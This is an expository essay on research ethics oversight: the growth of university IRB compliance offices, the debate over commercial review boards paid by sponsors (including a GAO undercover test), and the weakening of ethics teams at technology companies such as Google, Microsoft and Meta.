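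Preventing a suspension was also worth a lot of money. A 2007 survey that Babb cites put the median yearly cost of running an IRB at an academic medical centre at $781,224. If a suspension would cost a centre the $300 million that Hopkins briefly lost, an IRB office would pay for itself by preventing one every 384 years. This overstates the savings, because Hopkins was much larger than a typical centre and soon got its funding back. But centres couldn't count on a suspension being short. When OPRR stopped research at Duke, its March ban on research at a veterans' hospital in West Los Angeles was still in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Suspends Clinical Research at Duke* (1999).

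Babb compares IRB offices with the offices that handle job discrimination. In discrimination cases the threat is a lawsuit, and courts tend to reward visible signs of good faith, so a policy and a training day can give a company a lot of protection. An IRB office, by contrast, needs evidence about every decision. Its staff do apply the rules, so "symbolic" is a poor description of their work.

Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues (2007), in *Regulating Creativity*, describe the change at Northwestern University, where most of them worked. The IRB had once had two professional staff and one review panel. By 2007 the office employed 26 people, 21 of whom supported the IRB, and there were six panels. The basic form for a new social-science project had grown from two pages to twelve, and approval, which used to take around 48 hours, could take months. When panel members suggested ways to speed up the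 process, administrators often replied that OHRP would not approve, and for several years nobody had firm grounds to contradict them.

Much of this happened without new regulation. Northwestern, like many universities, treated federal advice as binding and applied the rules for federally funded research to projects with no federal money. Babb calls this phase hypercompliance. Review became so slow and expensive that from about the mid-2000s the offices tried to make it cheaper by using standard forms and software and by letting staff decide more cases without a board. Northwestern sent nearly all its social-science projects to a full board at the height of the panic, but only a tiny minority by 2007.

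The staff also became a profession. In the AAUP's *Outsourcing Ethics*, a review of Babb's book, the historian Zachary Schrag lists the organisations that grew up around them. One credentials administrators as "Certified IRB Professionals", another trains researchers online and gives them certificates, and a third accredits whole institutions for a substantial price. An institution can also send studies to a for-profit board. Schrag thinks the online training is superficial, but it leaves the institution with a record of it.

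Babb attributes this to a peculiarly American habit of leaving public tasks to private bodies. She notes that in Britain and France the government coordinates the committees that review clinical trials. Edward Dove, who has studied the British committees, mostly agrees, but he points out in Jotwell that full-time staff also run much of the work in Canada, and perhaps in Australia, where local institutions review research too. In Britain he found that committee members still played the central part. Having local boards under a distant regulator may therefore explain the shift to full-time staff better than anything specifically American, but this comparison covers only a few countries and nobody has tested the idea properly.

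### One interview study, reviewed twice

Suppose a sociologist named Marsh wants to interview 30 nurses about how they get through night shifts. The study involves no drugs or blood samples, but a nurse might admit to having fallen asleep on duty, and a manager who reads Marsh's article might recognise her.

In 1985 Marsh sends a two-page form to a faculty board, asking for approval to interview nurses. The chairman, a psychologist who does interviews himself, telephones to ask whether a manager could work out who said what, who will hear the tapes, and whether the nurses will understand that they can refuse. Her answers satisfy him, and she can start two days later. A different chairman who knew her and was busy that week might have approved the study without asking any questions.

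In 2003 she sends twelve pages to a compliance office, and a staff member asks different things:

- Is the project "research" as the federal regulations define it, and if so, which category of review does it need?
- Does the consent form contain every required element, or is Marsh asking for a waiver, and which kind?
- Where are her training certificate and the hospital's written permission?
- What exactly will she ask the nurses?

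The last question is awkward to answer, because in a good interview many of the questions depend on what the nurse has just said. Bledsoe and colleagues list an unplanned follow-up question and an extra interviewee among the small departures from an approved plan that could count as violations, so Marsh should get approval before talking to a thirty-first nurse who volunteers. The panel meets once a month and returns the form twice. The managers have also learned from the request for the hospital's permission that Marsh is coming, which may have made it easier for them to guess who talked to her.

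Ten years later, the same office might handle the study quickly. A staff member sees that it qualifies for exemption, sends Marsh a standard consent form and approves the project without any professor reading it. Staff approved Babb's interviews for her book this way. Marsh promises to use false names and lock up the recordings. These precautions help, but a false name won't hide the only male nurse on a small ward. A reviewer who knew hospitals might have thought of that, while one working through a checklist could have accepted the promise.

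The office does better than the faculty board if Marsh is careless. Its staff would notice that she had forgotten to tell the nurses they could stop, and would ask her about it even if the chairman was her friend. The faculty board is better at catching a problem that isn't on the form, provided a member happens to know about it. I have described an attentive chairman in 1985 and a later staff member who followed routine, but at some universities it was probably the other way around.

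### What researchers saw on the boards

Stark observed three boards, recorded some of their meetings, interviewed members and read the NIH's archives. She found that boards rely on what she calls local precedents, meaning rules of thumb from earlier cases. These help a board treat similar studies alike over time. But precedents differ between boards, so boards reviewing the same study can disagree about what counts as a risk.

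The board members Stark watched were not always timid. In one meeting, a psychologist wanted to let an investigator recruit the people she needed, though this stretched the rules. "Let's let her do it," he said, adding that she was very conscientious. The chairman accepted that they might one day have to apologise to the government and get their "hand slapped". This seems to conflict with the idea that fear of sanctions decides everything. But Stark picked boards she felt comfortable with, and says they were among the better ones she had come across. A board terrified of auditors would also be less likely to let a sociologist record its meetings.

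The evidence from Northwestern points the other way, but it has the opposite bias. Several of the authors had served on the university's boards or worked in its IRB office, and another, the sociologist Carol Heimer, chaired the IRB of the American Bar Foundation. They drew on their own memories and on emails from 27 colleagues in three departments, presumably including some of the angriest. A few of these colleagues said they had given up interviews or discouraged students from doing original research. Researchers outside fields such as education and psychology almost stopped studying children, and some interviewed adults about their childhoods instead. If a student's study was exempt because she only observed children, and she then joined their game of tag, she would have to fill in the same violation form as a doctor who accidentally doubled a patient's dose of radiation.

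Some of the excessive scrutiny that researchers blame on IRB staff came from the researchers' own colleagues on the review panels. New panel members typically arrived promising to stop the IRB from delaying harmless research, then became its harshest reviewers, because academics are trained to find fault. Staff sometimes had to save a project from their objections.

Stark heard a similar story from Ken, a statistician who joined an IRB intending to "set these people straight". In meetings he pressed his colleagues to advise on research designs without demanding changes, but he told Stark that he had also learned a lot about protecting subjects. Stark calls this mutual co-optation. This result is better than "co-optation" usually suggests, and it would have pleased the bioethicists who defended working with companies from the inside.

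### For and against the boards

Schrag, who also wrote *Ethical Imperialism*, a history of IRBs and the social sciences, thinks the system works well for drug companies and large universities and badly for scholars who study awkward topics. In the 1990s Babb travelled to a semi-authoritarian country and quoted professionals by name on their government's policies. She isn't sure a graduate student could do this today. Administrators told her they felt a duty to help their institutions avoid bad headlines, and a study can embarrass a university without endangering its participants.

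Carl Schneider, a law professor, goes further. In *The Censor's Hand: The Misregulation of Human-Subject Research* (2015), he argues that the system does more harm than good. His case depends partly on harms that are easy to overlook, because patients who would have benefited from an earlier result never learn that a board delayed it. These harms have to be weighed against the injuries that boards prevented, which are just as hard to see. Bledsoe and colleagues knew of cases where a board noticed a risk that the investigators had missed, but they knew of no credible study of whether review protects people overall.

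Stark's archival research refutes another common claim by social scientists, that Congress and the NIH meant to regulate only doctors. Stewart wrote in December 1966 that his policy covered the behavioural and social sciences. NIH lawyers also wanted to protect people's right to refuse, even for foolish reasons, as well as to protect them from injury. On that view, Marsh ought to ask the nurses' permission however harmless her questions are, but that doesn't mean she needs twelve pages to do it.

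Defenders of the present system can point out that no IRB doing its job could approve the Tuskegee study. Babb takes the apparent absence of biomedical research scandals in recent decades as a sign that the system works. Schrag replies that people have died in trials this century, and that whether a death becomes a scandal is a matter of opinion. The timing also weakens Babb's argument. The Tuskegee study and the other notorious abuses came to light before the 1974 Act, and volunteer faculty boards reviewed research for most of the next 25 years. If review ended open abuse, those volunteers deserve much of the credit, which leaves open what the paid offices added.

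Hopkins is probably the best evidence that compliance work added something. The dedicated volunteers on its review board approved a study of a chemical they knew too little about, without discussing it at a full meeting. A staff member with a checklist could have asked for the literature search and the name of the supplier. Some of the rules that sound most bureaucratic, such as the one requiring a majority of members to meet and discuss a study, exist to give somebody a chance to object. The missing minutes are different, because Hopkins could have typed up all 18 sets without making Roche any safer.

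The offices have probably also made review more consistent within each university, since a checklist doesn't depend on who chairs the board that year. Templates, certificates and accreditation should make review more alike across universities, though a bad question on a common template then reaches everyone who uses it. Dove quotes Babb as concluding that the system is "a great deal better than nothing", and that politicians hostile to regulation find it harder to dismantle because private institutions run it.

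### Fear of the regulator

Pressure from the regulator turned IRBs into compliance offices, and it worked on people who thought they were doing the right thing. Nobody had to pay a board for a favourable verdict. A university that had bought its board would have wanted quick approvals, especially for profitable research, but Northwestern delayed its own professors for months over harmless interviews.

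The NIH's budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion, so universities had more money to lose just as the suspensions began. Bledsoe and colleagues suspect that fear of losing this money drove the growth of the boards more than concern about abuse did. They can't prove it, but they point out that the boards began to regulate social-science research much more heavily even though nobody had reported increasing harm from it.

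The outcome can resemble a narrowed remit, one of the five forms of co-optation. Lilly's committee could discuss trials but not sales. An IRB office may have formal authority over the whole study but still focus mostly on the parts an auditor could check. The sociologist Robert Merton called this goal displacement, in which people adopt a rule to achieve something and following the rule gradually becomes the aim. But the two problems need different remedies. Restoring Lilly's committee would have required letting it see the sales plans. At Northwestern, clearer guidance from OHRP, or a penalty limited to the study at fault, might have shortened the twelve-page form considerably, while removing every company payment from the IRB would have done nothing about it.

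The two problems can also occur together. The crackdown reduced one ordinary conflict of interest at Duke, where the people in charge of grants had helped decide which studies could go ahead. But compliance office staff also work for the university and answer to its senior administrators. Babb says they may treat a company running a risky medical trial as "a valued client" while putting an unfunded anthropologist "through the third degree".

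## Do review boards paid by the companies they review protect people less well?

Commercial IRBs work outside the institutions that do the research and charge fees for reviewing it, so a drug company running a risky trial is their client. Official reports count them among "independent" boards, a group that also includes nonprofits. "Independent" means only that a board doesn't belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, and the board may still get most of its income from such organisations.

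### How a board earns its fees

Since 1981 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required a review board to approve drug trials in places such as private doctors' offices, which have no boards of their own. The company testing the drug, or a contract firm that runs the trial for it, sends the plan and the consent form to a commercial board and pays for the review. The board reviews an approved trial again each year, presumably for another fee, so it probably earns more from approving a trial than from rejecting it.

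The company also wants a quick answer, because delay postpones sales. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported approval times for four boards in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to approval, and two boards inside research institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards aren't many, but most of the experts GAO interviewed also thought independent boards responded faster. Independent boards often meet several times a week and can pay their members, while a university board relies largely on volunteers with other jobs.

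A trial at many sites used to need approval from a board at each one. In 2006 the FDA recommended using a single board, and since 2020 federal rules have required it for much of the multi-site research that the health department funds. Using a single board avoids much duplicated work, but a company then needs to satisfy only that board.

### Going to the board next door

Trudo Lemmens, a law professor at the University of Toronto, was one of the first to object to this arrangement. In *Ethics Review for Sale?*, Lemmens and Freedman (2000) argued that commercial boards have a "structural conflict of interest", which comes from the way the business works and so exists even if every member is honest. They also thought rules against conflicts of interest were essential because research review has few clear rules about what a board should approve, so outsiders can't simply check its decisions.

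Lemmens later joined Carl Elliott in a published debate, *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott, 2006). Lemmens and Elliott complained that American and Canadian regulations didn't stop a sponsor from choosing the board least likely to reject its trial. If one board was too strict, the sponsor could go "to the one next door". When defenders of the boards wrote in, Lemmens and Elliott restated their argument more carefully in *Research Ethics Boards* (2006). They said that the fee creates a conflict of interest, which is particularly dangerous because weak regulation lets sponsors shop around.

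A sponsor that tries review boards until one approves is like the company that asked five ethicists and reported the one who approved. Suppose only one board in three would approve a trial. If the boards decide independently, a sponsor willing to try three of them has about a 70% chance of approval. This could matter even if sponsors rarely do it, because a board that expects to lose a client over an awkward condition has a reason not to ask for it, and then there is no rejection to count.

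The Swiss canton of Basel stopped sponsors from choosing which board reviewed their drug trials. In 1999 the authorities learned that a contract firm there was recruiting asylum seekers and people from Eastern Europe for trials, with consent forms in languages they didn't understand. The firm's director, who had no licence to practise medicine, was also the trials' principal investigator and the local director of the commercial board that had approved them. Basel then gave its boards exclusive jurisdiction, so that sponsors could not pick a lenient one, and approved no commercial boards. The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the new rules.

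### The case for commercial boards

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, took the other side in the 2006 debate. He thought a board's for-profit status affected its taxes but was no guide to the quality of its work. University boards have conflicts too, since their members review colleagues' studies and their institutions want the money, prestige and early access to new drugs. Many university boards also charged companies about the same rates for reviews as for-profit boards did.

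Emanuel pointed out that the best-known failures, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, were all at nonprofit institutions. OHRP, the federal office that oversees the boards, had never suspended a for-profit one. The FDA had sent one warning letter to a for-profit board and hundreds to boards at nonprofit institutions. Four of the first eight organisations to receive full accreditation were for-profit boards. OHRP had also called on Western IRB, the largest commercial board, to re-review studies at universities where OHRP had suspended research.

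Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. OHRP officials told GAO that their authority over independent boards had been unclear until 2018, and they made no routine inspections of these boards before then, so they were unlikely to suspend any. There were also far fewer commercial boards to receive warning letters. But regulators asked Western to redo the suspended universities' work, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought Western was careless.

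The worst cases that Lemmens and Elliott described involved boards with unusually close ties to a contract research firm. One firm, SFBC International, paid undocumented immigrants to take part in drug trials in a converted Miami motel. The wife of one of its vice presidents owned the board that approved some of its trials. Emanuel replied that such anecdotes were no evidence against the major commercial boards, and he was right that a board with family ties to a client is a poor basis for judging boards with hundreds of clients.

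Western itself was harder to judge. Lemmens and Elliott, citing *Bloomberg Markets*, wrote that it had once reversed a decision under pressure from a sponsor. In a letter to the journal, *Research Ethics Boards* (Bowen 2006), Angela Bowen of Western wrote that the reviewers worked separately from the business and never came under pressure to change a decision. About a third of Western's work came from more than 400 companies, contract firms and foundations. With so many clients it could probably afford to lose one, though a few large drug companies may have mattered much more than the rest.

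Three members of a Canadian for-profit board, Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman, made a similar defence in *Research Ethics Boards* (2006). They said its reviewers were outside consultants who were paid a fee for their time, owned no part of the company and gained nothing from an approval. This removes the most obvious temptation, but somebody in the business presumably decides which consultants to use again, and in the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a flat fee still leaned toward their client's side.

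### Elliott's hospital board

Elliott had also served on a hospital's IRB. He says it kept approving placebo trials over objections and was later reconstituted. Members of a hospital IRB don't usually earn anything from a trial, but the hospital does, and it employs many of the members and the doctors whose studies they review.

One former member's story can't show that money explains those approvals, since many doctors sincerely defend placebo trials. There is better evidence that conflicts of interest are common on university boards. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members. Of those who said they had a conflict, 25% had voted on a study it affected, and 20% had not always told the board about it, down from 45% in a 2005 survey.

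Comparing commercial boards with local ones therefore means comparing two conflicts of interest. A hospital board may want to please the hospital, but the hospital can't easily replace it after every refusal, whereas a sponsor can drop a commercial board without giving a reason.

### A device that didn't exist

In 2009, the head of GAO's special investigations told Congress how his investigators had tested three independent review boards (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). They invented a device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a product called Adhesiabloc to help women heal after surgery. The product matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators based it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn because it harmed patients.

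One board, Coast IRB in Colorado, asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet, and the board approved the trial 7–0. Its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The application contained the false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, which Coast could have checked in an online database. Coast also never saw the animal studies mentioned in the application.

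The other two boards were much more careful. One asked for the results of the animal studies, and its manager later said she had worried that the device could cause infection or even sepsis. The other wanted to see the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. One of its members called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it. The investigators didn't know enough medicine to answer the questions, so they gave up on both boards. None of the three boards doubted the researcher's licence.

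Coast said it was the victim of a fraud. It complained that when it asked for proof of the researcher's licence, GAO forged one, according to Applied Clinical Trials. That is a fair excuse for accepting the licence, but it doesn't explain why the board thought the device was safe. In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to halt enrolment in existing ones, and it soon announced that it was closing (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*).

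The three boards were not a representative sample, because the investigators had picked ones that asked for relatively little paperwork. They also tested no university boards, so we can't tell whether the volunteers on those boards would have done better. All three boards earned fees from sponsors, and two still turned this one away, which shows that a paid board can do its job. But a real company would have needed only Coast's approval to go ahead with the study.

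The investigators also set up their own board, which had a website and a mailbox but no medical expertise, and advertised "Fast Approval!" Six real companies contacted it, and one sent a plan for adding a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery. The board could have legally approved the plan without being registered, because the trial had no federal money and involved no FDA-regulated product. The investigators registered the board with the health department anyway. The department's Office for Human Research Protections then had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month, and they did not check whether the information was true. Officials said they wouldn't consider such checks worthwhile even if they had more resources.

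### Two firms owned by investors

Commercial review kept growing after Coast closed. GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of clinical research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they made up only 2% of American boards. In 2021 they overtook university boards, whose share had fallen from 56% to 42%. FDA officials warned that the pandemic had interrupted work at universities and hospitals, which may have exaggerated the trend. But the FDA also found, in an assessment it finished in 2024, that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates.

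Two firms, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021, or around 44% of the total. Both belonged to private-equity investors, who generally buy companies, enlarge them through mergers and sell them at a profit. In 2006 Emanuel named five major commercial boards and challenged his critics to show that any of them did poor work. By 2017 four of the five had merged, Western with Copernicus to form WCG, and Chesapeake with Schulman to form Advarra.

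Opinions differed on what the investors had changed. One expert told GAO that these firms' staff were well trained and well resourced. Three others said for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve studies, and to do so quickly, to keep clients happy. Penn Medicine, describing a 2020 article on the subject, adds that investors want a quick return, which could make it harder to stay focused on ethics.

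Mergers may have made shopping around harder, because a sponsor that dislikes both firms has few other places to go. But a review firm may sell its clients other services, such as advice on designing the trial, as auditors did in Enron's day. GAO also lists the possibility that a review firm's owners invest in companies that sponsor research.

The independent boards GAO interviewed said they guarded against this by barring members from owning shares in the firm, keeping salespeople out of meetings, and keeping investors away from the studies under review. GAO relied on the boards' own accounts, and some of its experts said there was little evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

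GAO's interviews also suggest that independent boards monitor ongoing trials less closely than boards inside research institutions do. Four of the five institutional boards routinely visited research sites, compared with two of the six independent boards. Distance may explain this better than fees do, because the institutional boards also made no routine visits when they reviewed studies for others.

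### What inspectors found

The FDA inspected boards 1,599 times between 2010 and 2021 and found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of those inspections. The rate was 7% for independent boards and 10% for the boards that GAO calls private, which belong to research foundations or to businesses that don't provide medical care. University, hospital and government boards all had lower rates than these two groups.

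These figures are only weak evidence against commercial boards. In the FDA's later assessment, independent boards were less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. If that was also true from 2010 to 2021, the FDA inspected independent boards at most about 80 times, and 7% of 80 is five or six. At the overall rate of 4%, there would have been about three. The FDA's letters about serious violations also most often concerned poor minutes and missing written procedures, and a board can keep good records while making bad decisions.

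OHRP's inspections are even less useful for this comparison, since 88% of them involved university boards. OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations.

Few boards of any kind can expect an inspector soon. The FDA made an average of 133 inspections a year. Dividing the country's 2,303 active boards by 133 gives an average wait of about 17 years, but only 1,481 of those boards review research that the FDA regulates, so the wait is closer to 11. OHRP oversees 2,149 boards and aims for three or four routine inspections a year:

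| Agency | Boards it oversees | Inspections a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 1,481 | 133 | 11 years |
| OHRP, at four a year | 2,149 | 4 | 537 years |
| OHRP, at three a year | 2,149 | 3 | 716 years |

When choosing which boards to inspect, the FDA gives a lot of weight to the number of studies a board reviews, so a large commercial board should be inspected more often than once every 11 years. OHRP doesn't choose boards at random either. Its inspections are more thorough than the FDA's, with eight to ten people who read 30 to 50 study files and watch a meeting, but it completed only one routine inspection a year in 2018 and 2019. It also investigates complaints.

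### No measure of protection

Nobody knows whether people are less safe in trials that a commercial board has approved. Neither the FDA nor OHRP has assessed how well review protects people, and GAO points out that their inspections show only whether a board follows the regulations. Emanuel acknowledged in 2006 that no one had compared the two kinds of board directly, and this was still true in 2023.

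It is difficult to measure how well a board protects people. If a volunteer is injured, the fault may lie with the company, the doctor or the drug rather than the board, and injuries that a board prevented can't be counted. Comparing injury rates could also mislead, since the riskiest early trials may go to different boards from the later ones. One hospital told GAO that it may send later-stage trials to independent boards and review others itself.

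One method experts suggested to GAO was to give boards a mock study and see whether they notice its ethical problems. The undercover test was a crude version of this. Researchers could send the same flawed plan to a hundred panels at commercial boards and a hundred university boards, with the boards' consent but without telling them which study was fake. The results would show whether commercial reviewers miss more of the problems than university reviewers do, though not how many injuries a board prevents.

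The health department's Inspector General asked for work on such measures in 1998, as did a presidential commission in 2011 and GAO in 2023. After GAO's request, OHRP and the FDA held public meetings with experts. GAO later marked its recommendation as implemented, although the department adopted no new measure. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* proposes that Congress order the department to develop some.

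### The cuts at OHRP

GAO's other three recommendations, on the accuracy of the boards' registration data and the number of inspections the agencies need, were still open in December 2025. OHRP had about 21 people when GAO studied it, three or four of whom worked on compliance. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, says that OHRP had about ten after the cuts of spring 2025, and that full staffing would be about 40.

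The director of the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), Molly Klote, lost her job after six months, although she fought the decision and her dismissal did not take effect until July 2025. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged for another department to fund someone to study problems with the federal rules. On 31 March 2025, the health department also ended OHRP's outside advisory committee, which had advised OHRP in 2023 on how to measure whether review boards work (HHS, *SACHRP Committee*).

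Some of the people OHRP regulates wanted it restored. In a joint statement, *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)* (2025), the research-ethics organisations AEREO, PRIM&R, AAHRPP and CARE-Q urged the administration to protect and restore the office. AAHRPP accredits review boards, including all the major independent ones.

Little public information is available about OHRP's position in late 2026. In December 2025 the department told GAO that the loss of staff was slowing its work on the registration data and on choosing boards to inspect. An unsigned summary at PureSource News, apparently from 2026, also puts the staff at ten and says the policy, compliance and education divisions had gone about a year without directors. It quotes the department's press secretary saying that the office "remains fully engaged and capable".

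University offices expanded because they feared OHRP, and some of them may now relax. Commercial boards probably have more to fear from the FDA, because so much of their work is drug trials. The FDA told GAO that it plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. Inspecting every board it oversees that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it was making.

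## What has happened to ethics teams inside technology companies?

A drug company needs an IRB's approval to test a drug on people, but an American technology company can release a chatbot without an ethics board's approval. Its managers decide whether to have an ethics team, and they can close it. These teams are therefore closer to Lilly's Bioethics Committee than to a review board, though most of their members work full-time at the company and deal directly with its engineers.

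Many technology companies began doing ethics work around 2018, when public trust in the industry was falling. They published principles about fairness and transparency and hired people to apply them. Critics soon accused them of ethics washing, or using ethics work to look responsible or avoid regulation. Whether the accusation is fair depends largely on what the people companies hired were able to change.

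### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and four were machine-learning staff in other roles. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most secretive companies are probably underrepresented. The researchers changed the interviewees' names.

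The ethics workers found most of their colleagues friendly. "Kate", a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, said everyone was happy to help. But ethics workers rarely had the authority to require a change, so they depended on persuasion. "Dave" would find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting his results to it.

Even friendly colleagues had launch dates to meet. Product managers controlled the time and money, and product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when it was too late for large changes. The companies also judged their staff by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. "James" was an intern at a company that made its money from users' attention. To justify slowing the product down, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone, and he never saw anyone do this. He also had three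 bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Reorganisations are a serious problem for people who work by persuasion, because they lose their allies each time.

Ethics workers who have failed to persuade a product team may prefer to blame the company, just as the members of Brian's ethics boards had reason to think their boards worthwhile. But one of the four outsiders supports the ethics workers' account. "Siva", a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each team had its own standards and problems rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

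Dave eventually left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He had realised that if something went wrong near a launch, he would be the one to see it and might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Nobody had punished him, but the company had arranged things so that he would bear the risk of objecting.

### What reached the products

In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer asked more directly about results. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Five of the companies mainly served businesses and three ran social media platforms.

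Some of the companies had more concrete measures than any Brian found at SmithKline Beecham. They had a formal review, at least for products that their legal and policy staff considered risky. The product team had to document possible harms, and designated reviewers checked the product at several stages. The reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave others for a later version. Ethics staff had also built tools that worked without their involvement, such as filters for harmful content that any team could use, and fairness measures in the system where engineers compare versions of a product.

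But many of the interviewees admitted they had little idea how product teams reached their final decisions, like the third of Frankel's bioethics consultants who didn't know what had become of their advice. One said of a fairness measure that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Another recalled being told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think" before a major launch at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures.

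Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, probably because fixing a harm may delay a launch, while measuring it doesn't interfere with anyone's goals. An ethics team can therefore do a lot of technically impressive work without changing much.

The paper's title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Ethics staff got furthest when they could argue that regulators might soon require a change, that it would improve the product, or that it would help with a crisis. Other concerns were rarely a priority. Kate used the same strategy. She seldom said "fairness" or "ethics", and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. This strategy would be less useful when the product itself is the problem. Several people told Ali and colleagues about a feature where the right solution was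 not to use AI at all.

As a result, Kate's remit narrowed, although no charter required it. Unlike Lilly's bioethicists, who had no say over marketing, she could in principle have raised anything, but she learned which arguments worked. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also thought that product managers should make the final decision. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought it was right for product managers to decide, because the model also had to be useful and affordable. This is a reasonable opinion about who should run a product, although it could also reflect biased judgment.

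Neither study included product data or internal records that could confirm what the staff said. Several of Ahlawat's interviewees were also laid off, either before the study began or after their interviews. In one case, a company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked someone else to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

These interviews are now more than three years old. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of such work published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds that awareness has grown, the work has become more professional and routine, and more companies use tools and guidelines for it. But staff still often lack training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the subject well, but their employer has a stake in it.

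We can't tell from the review whether products became less harmful. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is what employees report. As with the IRBs, more professional work isn't in itself a sign of success.

### How to recognise a symbolic office

Outsiders can't interview everyone at a company, so they need some other way to tell whether its ethics office does anything. One approach comes from a theory of organisations that David Hickson and his colleagues published in 1971. They argued that a department has power when other departments depend on it, which requires three things:

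- It deals with uncertainties that affect the rest of the organisation.
- Nobody else can easily take its place.
- It is central, meaning that its work is connected with that of other departments and the organisation would soon be in trouble without it.

Scholars of technology policy have applied this theory to AI companies. They consider an ethics office merely symbolic if the company advertises it as promoting ethical values but it lacks this kind of power, however thoughtful its members are. They would ask whether the office sets specific requirements for the people who build products, whether any project needs its approval, and whether it has ever refused approval. They would also ask about its budget, who can dismiss its members, and whether former employees are free to criticise the company. If a company boasts about its ethics office but won't answer these questions, they would count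 that as evidence against the office, though not as proof.

The questions seem more useful than the theory. A company can easily publish a charter, but it is harder to fake an example of a product that its ethics office turned down. The theory also misclassifies some of the bioethics cases. Advanced Cell Technology's board apparently held up a cloning project for 18 months, but the company carried on without difficulty when the board later lost its influence. The board was never central in Hickson's sense, so by this test it was symbolic even when it was doing its best work. A university's IRB office passes the test easily, since the university couldn't do much of its research without it, but the office may use much of its power on paperwork.

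The scholars accept that power isn't enough, because a powerful office could still be too small for its company, apply its principles only when convenient, or help cover up misconduct.

The theory is better at explaining why ethics offices are so fragile. A company will depend on one only if someone, such as a regulator, customers, or employees it can't easily replace, would punish it for not having one. OHRP and the FDA back IRB offices, but most of the teams in the interview studies had at most the support of a sympathetic executive.

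### Google's council and its ethical AI team

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year, and Google's developers could ignore their advice. Employees and outside critics objected to its membership, especially Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council after nine days, saying it couldn't work as intended in the current environment.

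Google's council is probably the most cited example of ethics washing in AI. Its design suggests that it was meant to be symbolic, but it closed before it had given any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have listened. George Poste's board at SmithKline Beecham had a similar design, yet he kept it secret, so a weak design doesn't prove that a company wants an ethics board for show. Closing Google's council wasn't a penalty for criticism, because its members hadn't criticised anything.

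The next dispute was over a 2020 paper on the dangers of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, worked on the paper with others. Managers asked for it to be withdrawn or for the Google employees' names to be removed. Gebru left in December. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said that the paper had ignored relevant research, and that the company had accepted Gebru's resignation because it couldn't meet her conditions for staying. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

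Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. The company said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

Gebru's departure fits the penalty form fairly well, even if we accept much of Google's account. The dispute began with criticism of a technology that mattered to the company, and Google chose to end her employment immediately instead of continuing to negotiate. Mitchell's case is less clear. Companies fire people for moving confidential files, but they may also enforce such rules more strictly against someone who has embarrassed them. We would need to know how Google treated other employees who did the same thing to tell which happened here.

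Penalties can also affect people who never experience one, and the evidence of this is slightly better at technology companies than it was after Lilly withdrew its gift from the Hastings Center. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru as proof of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this work. They didn't say which criticisms they had withheld as a result.

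### Microsoft and Meta

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. The team once had about 30 people, but a reorganisation the previous autumn had reduced it to seven. Microsoft said that it remained committed to responsible AI and had added people elsewhere to work on it. It also still had its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Former members of the ethics and society team said their team had turned those rules into product designs.

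That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that builds its generative AI products, and others went to work on AI infrastructure. Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

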